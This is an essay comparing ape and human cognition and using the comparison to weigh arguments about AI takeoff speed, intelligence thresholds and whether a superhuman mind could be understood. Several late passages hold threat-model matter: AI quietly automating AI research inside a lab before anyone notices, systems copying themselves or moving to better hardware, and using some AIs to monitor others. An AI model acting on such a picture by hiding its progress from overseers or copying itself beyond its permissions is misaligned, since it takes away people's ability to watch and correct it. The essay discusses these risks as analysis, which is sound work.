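Our species lived without farming for about 96% of its history, although the earliest *Homo sapiens* already had brains about as large as ours. So a brain of modern size doesn't quickly produce modern technology. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, adds that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn from one another. Someone comparing a wooden spear with a termite mound 100,000 years ago might not have predicted that humans would develop far more complex technology.

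The delay may have had causes other than the slow growth of knowledge. Early *Homo sapiens* skulls were less rounded than ours and reached their present shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so their brains may have differed from ours in ways that size doesn't show. The climate was also colder and less stable for most of this time. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently in the few thousand years after the last ice age ended, which suggests that they had been capable of it for a while. A delay of nearly 300,000 years is also short by evolutionary standards, at about a twentieth of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

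### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The best-known comparison of apes and humans on one set of tests is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten tasks were about the physical world and included keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools. The other six were social and included copying a solution and working out what another person wants.

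The team was testing two ideas. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, the children should be ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from one another, the children should be ahead mainly on the social tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for the two averages and for some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
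|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Telling from a rattle which cup holds food | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get food that is out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following another person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Pointing to the cup that holds a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

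The averages fit the idea of a special talent, but the children also beat the chimpanzees on three tasks about causes that required a judgement before acting, such as the one with the rattle. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality might be reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

People ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children. The team answers that whether the partner was a human or another ape made no significant difference in earlier studies with the same social tasks. The team also found that the apes were bolder than the children with strangers and new objects. De Waal gives a reason to stay cautious. His capuchin monkeys once did badly at recognising faces, but only on a particular day of the week, when the student running the sessions fidgeted and made them nervous.

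*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and five baboons scored about as well as apes on the same tasks. The monkeys have much smaller brains, and their ancestors separated from those of apes 24 to 29 million years ago. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on spatial tasks and better than both monkey species on causal reasoning, mostly because no monkey used the stick as a tool. The macaques did better than the apes at reading people's gaze and intentions. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens also perform about as well as great apes.

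Tests that barely distinguish chimpanzees from macaques can't establish that chimpanzees do as well as toddlers. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that some tasks were too hard for any monkey or ape to show its ability, and others were so easy that most did well. Guessing also makes scores on the physical tasks less informative, because on nine of the ten, a participant who guessed would be right a third or half of the time.

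The children were also very young. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes an experiment on older ones. A peanut lay in a tube too narrow to reach into, and could be retrieved only by adding water until it floated to the top. Five of 44 chimpanzees worked this out and spat water into the tube. All five were among the 21 whose tube already contained some water. In that easier version, 17% of four-year-olds succeeded, 50% of six-year-olds and 75% of eight-year-olds. When the tube was dry, no chimpanzee or four-year-old succeeded, but 42% of eight-year-olds did.

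The children's improvement with age isn't clean evidence of growth in the individual mind, even though nobody taught them the trick. An eight-year-old has had years of baths, toys and school in which to learn that things float, and the children also had a jug to pour from. The tests on toddlers therefore show that humans learn from others far better than apes do from an early age, but they are little evidence of how an adult without inherited knowledge would compare with an adult ape.

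### Ayumu

The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people comes from Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as when we add up a bill. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the main test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

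Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, got about 79% of trials right when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, about as long as one eye movement takes. None of nine university students came close. The students did worse as the display time fell from 650 to 210 milliseconds, while Ayumu's score hardly changed.

But Ayumu had practised, unlike the students. Each chimpanzee had ten test sessions of 50 trials, after long training with numerals, while each student had one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and both matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on 200 trials a day, five days a week, for 15,000 trials in all. They finished their training at 98% and 100%, and then did better than Ayumu at his shortest display time. Ayumu wasn't typical of chimpanzees either. His mother,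 Ai, the best of the three adults, scored below the average student.

The original claim still circulates. Vinding repeats it in his essay against the comparison with apes, and Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, describes spreading it himself and then retracting it. The people who matched Ayumu did so with five numerals, but de Waal says that Ayumu can recall up to nine with 80% accuracy, which no person had done when he wrote. One chimpanzee may therefore be better than people at one unusual task. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared the skill to eidetic imagery, a snapshot-like memory that is more common in children than in adults. Read and colleagues deny that the skill is working memory.

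On other tests, chimpanzees seem to hold less in mind than we do. Read and colleagues estimate that they can hold about two items, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for people. Part of their evidence is nut-cracking at Bossou in Guinea, where a chimpanzee has to combine a stone anvil, a nut and a stone hammer. A quarter of the chimpanzees there never learn to do it, though they watch others every day. Some put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, and others hammer a nut that is lying on the ground. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where exposed tree roots serve as anvils, every chimpanzee learns. Read and colleagues think chimpanzees don't need to hold the root in working memory because it is always there, so they only have to keep the nut and the hammer in mind.

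A card game gives more direct evidence than this explanation, which infers a number from a habit. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues had chimpanzees and people turn over hidden cards to find matching pairs. Read and colleagues report that chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four, while people moved further ahead of chance as the number of pairs rose.

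Some researchers see a smaller difference in working memory. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* describes a 2019 study that supports this view, though the chimpanzees, unlike people, used no search strategies to make the task easier. The estimate of seven items for people also includes the benefit of such strategies. Many psychologists now think people can attend to only about four items at once, so the gap between chimpanzees and people may be closer to two against four than to two against seven.

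### Inherited knowledge

Michael Tomasello, a member of Herrmann's team, thinks that humans are special because they learn through other people and work with them towards shared goals. These abilities make *cumulative culture* possible, in which each generation inherits knowledge and tools and improves them. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use cumulative culture to explain why humans live in more kinds of place than any other land animal. They think that people survive in difficult places by learning from those who already live there. The usual explanation is that we are clever enough to work out how to live anywhere, but they think no individual is that clever.

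Lost explorers come close to a natural experiment on how well people survive without local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed to the Canadian Arctic with two ships and more than a hundred men, and all of them died after ice trapped the ships. According to *Cultural Evolution* (2015), no British polar expedition had ever been better equipped, and local foragers had thrived in the same land for almost a thousand years. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian outback beside a creek full of fish that they couldn't catch. They had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a fern, so they made it too, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely, and it slowly poisoned them as they ate their fill. Their companion, John King, survived because local people took him in.

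The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* concludes that the British explorers lacked local knowledge rather than intelligence, and that two years was too short to acquire it. The stories show that educated adults can't quickly reinvent what a foraging people knows, but not that human brains give little advantage, since chimpanzees on the same ice would have died within days. Franklin's men may also have failed for other reasons, such as disease or having so many people to feed.

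Some of this knowledge is hard for any individual to discover. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. The amounts that do long-term harm are too small to taste, so a clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, from 2020, uses this example to explain why some customs survive only if people don't think too hard about them. It also argues that many people of modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, produce better solutions than any single genius could. Even the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions before reaching its current form.

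A society can also know more than any of its members. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) traces this to how hunter-gatherers live. They move often and have friends and relatives in many camps, so no one has to remember everything. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), writing took this much further by allowing communities of knowledge to span the world. But writing is too recent to explain how people reached the Arctic.

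Other animals have culture too, which is a difficulty for the cultural explanation. Apes pass on some habits, and *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity*, a 2025 review, gives the example of migration routes that hoofed animals learn from one another. These traditions seldom build on themselves as ours do. The usual explanation is that people copy much more accurately than other animals, and the children's 86% against the chimpanzees' 10% supports this. But accurate copying is an ability of individual minds, so the cultural explanation still depends on human brains being unusually good at copying.

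Culture may also have made individuals cleverer. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that animals with more chances to learn from others gain more from a good brain, so evolution also improves their ability to learn alone. If this happened in our ancestors, culture and brains grew together, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them with human abilities.

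### A difference in kind

Povinelli explains the gap by what each species can think about. Chimpanzees and people both form concepts of things they can observe, such as trees, faces and threatening calls, but in his view only people form concepts of things nobody can observe, such as gravity, God or another person's beliefs. His evidence includes an experiment in which a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two caretakers, one with her eyes covered and the other with her mouth covered. Two-year-old children begged from the caretaker who could see them, but the chimpanzees didn't distinguish between the two.

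In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli proposed a more general version. They accepted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two shapes matching, but argued that no other animal reasons about relations between relations, as we do when we see that a password is to an account what a key is to a door. They thought that this one ability lies behind much of what is distinctive in human language, science and understanding of other people, so that our minds differ from those of apes in kind and not just in degree.

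De Waal calls the belief in such a break "Neo-Creationism", because it accepts evolution for the body but not for the mind. This isn't fair to Povinelli, who describes the new ability as having evolved on top of the old ones. That would explain why chimpanzees and people behave so alike from day to day. De Waal makes a better argument when he points out that researchers have repeatedly found abilities once claimed to be uniquely human, such as making tools, in other animals.

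More recent findings also go against Povinelli's view. Read and colleagues list reports that chimpanzees can take another's visual perspective and tell what others know, and perhaps attribute beliefs to people. Povinelli's defenders can reply that an animal might do all this by learning rules about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant male is facing. Schmitt and colleagues say much the same about their own macaques' high scores. But if such rules can explain any success, no experiment could count against Povinelli's view, which is a weakness in it.

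Pothos and Widdows reject the idea that humans differ in kind from other animals. They think the greatest human achievements require invention, complex inference, a body, self-awareness and language, and they conclude that many animals have all of these to some degree, except complex language. That is a large exception, and they also acknowledge that there is no evidence of animals doing science.

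### More of the same capacity

A third family of explanations is that humans simply process more information. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that we don't need a new kind of thinking to explain the difference, because our ancestors' brains came to hold and process more at once, which improved memory, learning and reasoning together. This view fits the neuron counts and the gradual growth of the brain since our lineage separated from the chimpanzees'. Read and colleagues, who also stress capacity, add that stone tools became more complex over the same period as working memory grew. But they infer the working memory of extinct species from indirect evidence, so this support is weaker than it sounds.

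Greater capacity could still explain why humans are more capable than apes, even though toddlers did not beat chimpanzees on physical tasks, because a two-year-old's working memory has barely begun to grow. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees perform like children of four or five, whatever the type of test, and that children keep improving until puberty.

Greater working memory capacity could also produce what looks like a difference in kind. To see that a password is to an account what a key is to a door, we have to keep four things in mind at once. A creature that can hold only two will always fail, while one that can hold four may succeed, even though they differ only in how much they can hold. Nut-cracking may have a similar threshold at three items. We can't yet tell whether Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli found a separate ability or the effect of crossing such a threshold.

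None of this explains why human brains grew and those of other apes didn't. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, sets out many competing proposals. Some concern what drove the growth, such as smaller prey that forced hunters to become more skilful, or the demands of forming alliances and deceiving rivals. Others concern how the body could fuel a large brain, such as through a better diet that allowed a smaller gut. Richerson and Boyd, in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, discuss the idea that the unstable ice-age climate was responsible. If so, humans are more an ordinary adaptation to a particular way of life than a revolutionary breakthrough.

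### How much of each gap lies in individual minds

Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. As an adult, this person might find less food in a forest than a chimpanzee that had learned from its mother. But the person would still have an ability to learn that the chimpanzee lacks, and would use it as soon as there were others to learn with. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language. Within a few years the children had created one, something no group of apes has done, and younger pupils made it more complex.

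Years of teaching have not given chimpanzees a child's grasp of numbers. A chimpanzee named Ai learned to label quantities with numerals in the 1980s, and her companions have been taught too. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), the chimpanzees worked with two-digit numerals but had trouble putting five of them in order, even when all five stayed visible. A child learns the rule for counting with far less teaching and can then go on counting for as long as she likes.

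An ape's brain gains little from inherited knowledge, and a human brain without it can do few of the things that impress us. Because the two factors depend on each other, we can't assign a percentage to either, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can still explain particular steps. The step from an ape to a human without inherited knowledge is due to individual minds, but nobody knows how large it is. The step from there to an educated human is due to inherited knowledge, because the brain is the same. In the nineteenth century Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that people in societies without writing had brains nearly as good as those of European scholars, and was puzzled because this seemed more than their way of life required. The step from an educated human to a society comes from having many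 people, specialisation and records.

An educated human can learn more than an ape because of their brain, but most of what they know comes from other people. Differences between individual minds explain why chimpanzees have never built a city, but not why humans took nearly 300,000 years to build one. Almost everything humans have that makes the gap between a civilisation and a group of apes look so enormous dates from the last 12,000 years, and no known change in the brain during that time comes close to explaining it. The period before 35,000 years ago is less clear, because the shape of the skull was still changing. If the brain was also improving then, some of what looks like slow cultural growth was really improvement in individual minds.

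## Can a step like the one from ape to human happen again?

Humans pulled far ahead of the other apes once, through a mixture of better brains and inherited knowledge. People who expect machines to leave us behind in the same way rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full:

1. Humans are far more capable than other apes.
2. A modest change in brains produced this difference.
3. Engineers can change machines by much more than evolution changed our ancestors' brains.
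4. Therefore machines can exceed humans by as much as humans exceed apes, or by more.

Nobody in the dispute denies the first premise, at least for people who have inherited what earlier generations learned. The third is also hard to deny. Our brains are three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, whereas Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold every year. Brain size is also limited by the birth canal and the food supply.

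Critics dispute either the second premise or the inference to the conclusion. The inference needs an unlisted premise, that improvements above the human level have effects about as large as the ones that led up to it. Suppose a girl grows ten centimetres in a year and can see over the garden wall for the first time. If she grows another ten, she'll see a bit more of the neighbour's garden, but that is a smaller change than going from not seeing it to seeing it.

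Some people also argue that AI will at some point become much more capable very quickly, because humans did so within a few million years, which was very fast compared with what came before. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this argument intuitively compelling in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Someone could reject it and still believe that machines will end up far more capable than us.

### Steps from zero to one

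Vinding rejects both the second premise and the missing one. He thinks two things separate us from chimpanzees today: a symbolic language in which we can store and develop knowledge, and technology that each generation improves. Both were steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. We can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could at best predict them slightly better. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, but nobody can discover it again. Vinding sees using more energy and storing more information as extensions of what we already do.

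He also points out that neither step happened when our lineage separated from the chimpanzees'. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but there was nobody to teach them. The leap therefore came between early humans and us, through exchanges among many brains. Vinding concludes that a single machine with a better "brain" is unlikely to pull suddenly far ahead of the rest of the world. He still sees risks from AI, but thinks people who expect one decisive machine neglect broader ones, such as those from culture and institutions.

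Vinding's account of when the leap happened fits the long delay before farming and cities. His claim that nothing like it can happen again is weaker, because whether a step goes from zero to one depends on how we describe it. He contrasts the energy that animals get by digesting food with the hundreds of quintillions of joules that humanity now uses each year, which is roughly twenty times the energy in the food we eat. That increase didn't start from zero, and it needn't be the last of its kind, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as we use.

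Even if language and cumulative technology were unique steps, there could be others that we haven't thought of, just as no chimpanzee could have known that it lacked language.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

If greater intelligence reliably led to dominance, we should see it among other animals too. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a 2023 forum post, finds no general pattern of more intelligent animals wiping out the less intelligent ones that threaten them or controlling the local ecosystem. Chimpanzees, for example, are presumably more intelligent than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the lives of these predators, which sometimes kill them.

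The post describes its ideas as underinformed musings and invites corrections, but it makes a good point. Relative brain size grows by a larger ratio from mice to chimpanzees than from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second step led to cities. Our advantage over other animals therefore seems to come from crossing a threshold. The post leaves open whether another threshold lies between us and future machines, and finds no reason to be 90% confident that one does.

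A defender of the comparison could reply that all other animals are so limited that strength and teeth matter more than small differences in intelligence. But then humans would be the only species in which intelligence has mattered this much, and so the only case we can learn from. Readers of the post disagreed about where a second threshold might be. One suggested the ability to make copies of oneself and live indefinitely. Another thought there can't be one, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so machines could only do it faster.

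### What natural selection favoured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes the conclusion about speed. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects a gradual *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so people will build slightly worse versions of any extremely intelligent AI first, and those would already transform the world. The takeoff he calls gradual is still much faster than most people expect.

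The history of apes looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since our ancestors of a few million years ago were similar to us in many ways but did not transform the world. Christiano answers that natural selection among chimpanzees hardly favoured making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities, our ancestors improved very quickly. Developers, by contrast, want AI to be useful at every stage, so they should find such improvements as they go along.

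Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in the comments on Ngo's post. Someone studies physics for years, which takes a good deal of mathematics, and then takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity better. He learns algebra much faster than an ordinary beginner. A graph of his skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, while a graph of his skill in physics would show steady progress, because he was trying to learn physics.

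Ngo thinks culture may instead be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. Counting the inventor's generation, the skill then lasts on average for

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

generations. At 90% accuracy that is 10 generations, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. If an animal's memory and attention improved slowly and steadily, the value of culture would shoot up near the end, even if natural selection had favoured culture all along. AI might also have abilities that are worth little until others are good enough.

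Ngo put a 40% chance on this being the main reason other species lack advanced culture, 45% on Christiano's explanation, and 15% on culture being too complicated for less capable animals to acquire. He describes the numbers as very rough.

Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement promptly. Mainstream AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone overlooks an idea, it may have a much larger effect when someone finds it. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, which would repeat the situation Christiano describes in apes.

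So far, the evidence favours Christiano. Chimpanzees never developed technology beyond simple tools, but AI systems with large gaps in their abilities already do valuable work. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also report that algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many small improvements, with few breakthroughs.

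This record covers only systems like today's. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that the human brain shows such a core is possible. A system built around it would, on this view, need far less computing power to train than today's language models. If this is right, we can't predict from the steady progress of language models what would happen after such a discovery. The brain proves that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but not that the design behind it is simple.

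Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related argument. Evolution, a slow process, produced human learning, a much faster one, and the argument predicts that training will likewise create something inside an AI that improves far faster than training can improve it. One reason to agree with Pope is that culture produced a huge gain by preserving knowledge, nearly all of which had previously died with the animal that learned it. Developers already save what a model learns in training, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

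Neither side has settled the matter. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Would the argument have ruled out humans?

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

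Chollet thinks no intelligence is general, because every mind is specialised for a particular body, environment and kind of problem. He also argues that if intelligence determined what people can achieve, those with the highest IQs would take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky asks whether such arguments would also have ruled out humans. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human can walk on the Moon, and human minds work there even though they evolved on Earth.

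Machines can exceed the best human performance. No person could start with only the rules of Go and, working alone, become better than the world's masters, but AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, did so after three days of playing against itself.

Yudkowsky also explains why the cleverest people are a poor guide to what a new design could do. Suppose an ability depended on ten genetic variants, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex machinery in the brain must therefore be shared by nearly everyone, so even Einstein had a very good version of the standard brain.

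This is a sound way to use the comparison with apes. One counterexample can refute a claim that something is impossible, but it can't show that the thing will happen, and Yudkowsky says his reply isn't meant to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He and Soares make a similar point in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They write that chimpanzee brains are very similar to ours but about a quarter the size, and that ours contain no extra "be very smart" module. If so, modest changes in design can have very large effects, and nothing suggests that the human level is a natural ceiling.

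Chollet's argument about culture is harder to answer. He calls a smart human raised in the jungle "but a hairless ape", and expects an AI with a superhuman brain to achieve little more than a clever person would in the same surroundings. Yudkowsky replies that children's need for human company doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from that company. Children who grow up without seeing anything also develop poor vision, but that doesn't mean the brain's machinery for vision comes from outside. This is a fair reply about children, but it doesn't explain why technology advanced so slowly in societies where every child had company.

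Yudkowsky thinks an AI could make the remaining discoveries much faster than we can. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than humans but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that progress in AI might then speed up by only fifty times, which would still be enormous. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are a poor guide to how much AI could speed up other fields, because a computer can play out a game of Go immediately, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

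Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, and Yudkowsky infers from this that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable. But the earliest *Homo sapiens* already had brains about as large as ours. We can't tell whether growth stopped because a bigger brain no longer helped much or because it would have needed too much energy and been too big to be born.

### Choosing a comparison

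Some critics would give up arguing from analogies. They complain that people who write about AI risk choose whichever analogy supports their view. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now and attack you later, could just as well have chosen a golden retriever. The critics accept that an analogy can explain an idea. But to use one as evidence of what is likely, we would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way, such as the leopards.

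The critics expect AI systems to develop inside our society, learning from our writing and doing jobs that we choose for them. Humans did not develop this way among apes. This is a strong objection to using apes to show that disaster is probable, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which only has to show that something is possible. People who extrapolate from current trends also depend on a comparison, because they assume that future AI will resemble current AI.

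### How machines differ from a cleverer ape

AI starts with what humans have written down. A language model can absorb much of it in a few months of training, so the long delay before humans built cities is no reason to expect a similar delay for machines. But a model can get this benefit only once, and afterwards it has to discover things that nobody has written down. One reader of the 2023 post doubts that modern computers and code would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.

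Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds, all of which increase with more computing power:

- They can take in several books in seconds and produce output just as quickly.
- They can think faster, or follow many lines of thought at the same time.
- They can hold far more in working memory than we can and memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to a better one.
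- People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause them or restore them from a backup.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, for example by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them.

Copying and sharing matter most for the comparison with apes. If humans surpassed apes mainly because we became good at passing on knowledge, machines that pass it on without loss could surpass us for the same reason. This makes Vinding's account of how we got ahead less reassuring than it first appears. In the discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, its author isn't convinced by this argument, because the change from hardly accumulating knowledge to accumulating it may matter more than any later improvement. Another participant imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on, and finding the changes overwhelming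 after a few such days. We would be in roughly that position in a world full of machines that thought and acted thirty times as fast as we do.

The number of AI copies could matter as much as their speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a million dollars now would cost about 15 dollars in eight years, so a million dollars would pay for about 65,000 copies.

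These advantages have limits. Systems can average their learning only if they are nearly identical, and a system can't always learn how to act from a record of what another system did. Genewein and colleagues also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because we can take in and express so little at a time. Machines without that constraint may never need to form such ideas.

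Several companies and countries are developing AI at once, whereas gorillas had to deal with a single species. If their AI systems keep pace with one another, none will gain the decisive lead that Vinding thinks people worry about too much, and we might use some to monitor others. But competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect humans, just as wars between human nations did little to protect gorillas.

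People can also study AI before it surpasses them. Apes couldn't test early humans, examine their brains or decide which of them should reproduce. Developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations, examine its internal workings and refuse to release it. This may be the most important difference in our favour, but it helps only if we know what to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could have told from primate brains alone which kind would lead to a society that walked on the Moon. Ngo adds that we understand neural networks in less detail than other technology, because an automatic process sets most of their details.

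### What a second threshold would look like

At a threshold, a small change in one quantity produces a very large change in another. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which cause an average of *k* further atoms to split. The formula for the lifetime of a skill applies here, with *k* in place of *p*. If *k* is 0.9, one split leads to 10 splits in total, and if *k* is 0.99, it leads to 100. At 1, the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows until something stops it.

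AI research could have a threshold of this kind. If each improvement allowed AI systems to find 0.9 further improvements of the same size, progress would go ten times as far as human researchers could take it alone, but it would fade if the researchers stopped working. If that number were above 1, progress would continue without them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much warning we would get. In their exchange, Yudkowsky grants that thresholds have near misses, such as a pile of uranium just short of a self-sustaining reaction, but says that these don't look like the real thing. A physicist who measured the neutrons could still watch *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, approach 1 and predict when it would get there, as Enrico Fermi's team did in Chicago in 1942, even though someone standing next to the pile might notice nothing. To get similar warning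 for AI, we would have to measure how much of the progress comes from AI systems themselves and how much further progress each improvement brings.

Growth can also look like a jump without any threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI and each step is only a little faster than the last. If the steps became fast enough, they would look to us like a sudden leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a historical example. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single curve of accelerating growth, yet on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden.

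It therefore helps to look at how long each doubling takes, which stays the same under ordinary exponential growth and gradually shrinks under accelerating growth. A threshold would show up as a sharp break from the earlier trend. By the METR figures given earlier, the length of the tasks that AI can do doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The later estimates are very imprecise, but the figures suggest acceleration without a clear break.

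Christiano proposes a test for whether takeoff is gradual. If it is, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so neither has happened yet. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks the one-year doubling, or a catastrophe, could come without a four-year doubling before it.

Epoch AI's idea of testing models on something no company has trained for would also help here, since a new general ability should improve a system's neglected weak spots too. Another clue is how useful slightly weaker systems are. Our ancestors' relatives gained nothing from being nearly human, but AI models somewhat behind the leaders can still do much of the same work. If the best system could suddenly do important things that its nearest rivals couldn't do at all, that would suggest a threshold.

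Some of these signs might be visible only inside a company. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AI could quietly learn to automate all AI research in a laboratory, with no earlier event to alert the public. They don't claim to know how close that is. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the same website, they suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, like the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains, but they add "Or maybe not!"

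A fourfold increase in scale is not enough by itself to produce such a step. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so developers have already made about ten increases of that size. The models improved, but none of these increases produced anything like the gap between chimpanzees and people. Training compute is only a rough counterpart to brain size, however, and past increases don't rule out such a gap from the next one. Brains grew larger many times in animal history before one increase led to a species that built cities.

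## Could a smarter mind be beyond our understanding, as we are beyond an ape's?

A gorilla in a zoo may live in the middle of a city, but it has no idea what a city is. People who rely on the human-to-ape comparison often expect us to end up in the same position, surrounded by the works of a mind that makes no sense to us. Whether that could happen depends on what it means to understand a mind. The word covers at least four abilities:

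- **Describing** a mind means knowing in general terms what it is, what it might want and what limits it.
- **Predicting** a mind means knowing what it will do in a particular situation.
- **Following** its reasoning means going through the steps and seeing why each one is right.
- **Checking** its results means finding out whether they are correct, with or without the reasoning.

We often have one of these abilities without the others. Most people can describe what a tax lawyer does but couldn't follow a tax lawyer's argument. A patient can check that a knee works again after an operation without knowing any surgery.

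Apes have some of these abilities towards us, to a small degree. A chimpanzee can predict that its keeper will bring food in the morning, and it can check that a nut someone cracked for it is open. It can't follow the reasoning behind anything more complicated. When a vet vaccinates the chimpanzee, it feels the needle, but it will never find out that the vaccine worked, because the result is an illness that doesn't happen. It also seems entirely unable to describe a human mind in general terms, since that takes abstract concepts and probably language.

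### Describing any possible mind

The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Vinding quotes, disputes the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argues that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they don't seem to understand anything abstractly. In his view, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly, and we have learned a good deal about minds from computer science, neuroscience and research on animals. Hanson thinks this is enough for us to understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including many far more capable than ours.

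The technology writer Ramez Naam tests this on an extreme case, a *Matrioshka brain*, which is a shell of computers built around a star to use all its energy. He says he could calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. The speed of light would limit communication between such brains around different stars. The star nearest to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so getting an answer from there would take at least eight years. Resources would still be finite, so Naam expects patterns of information inside the brain to compete, and he thinks game theory and evolutionary theory could describe the resulting parasites and alliances.

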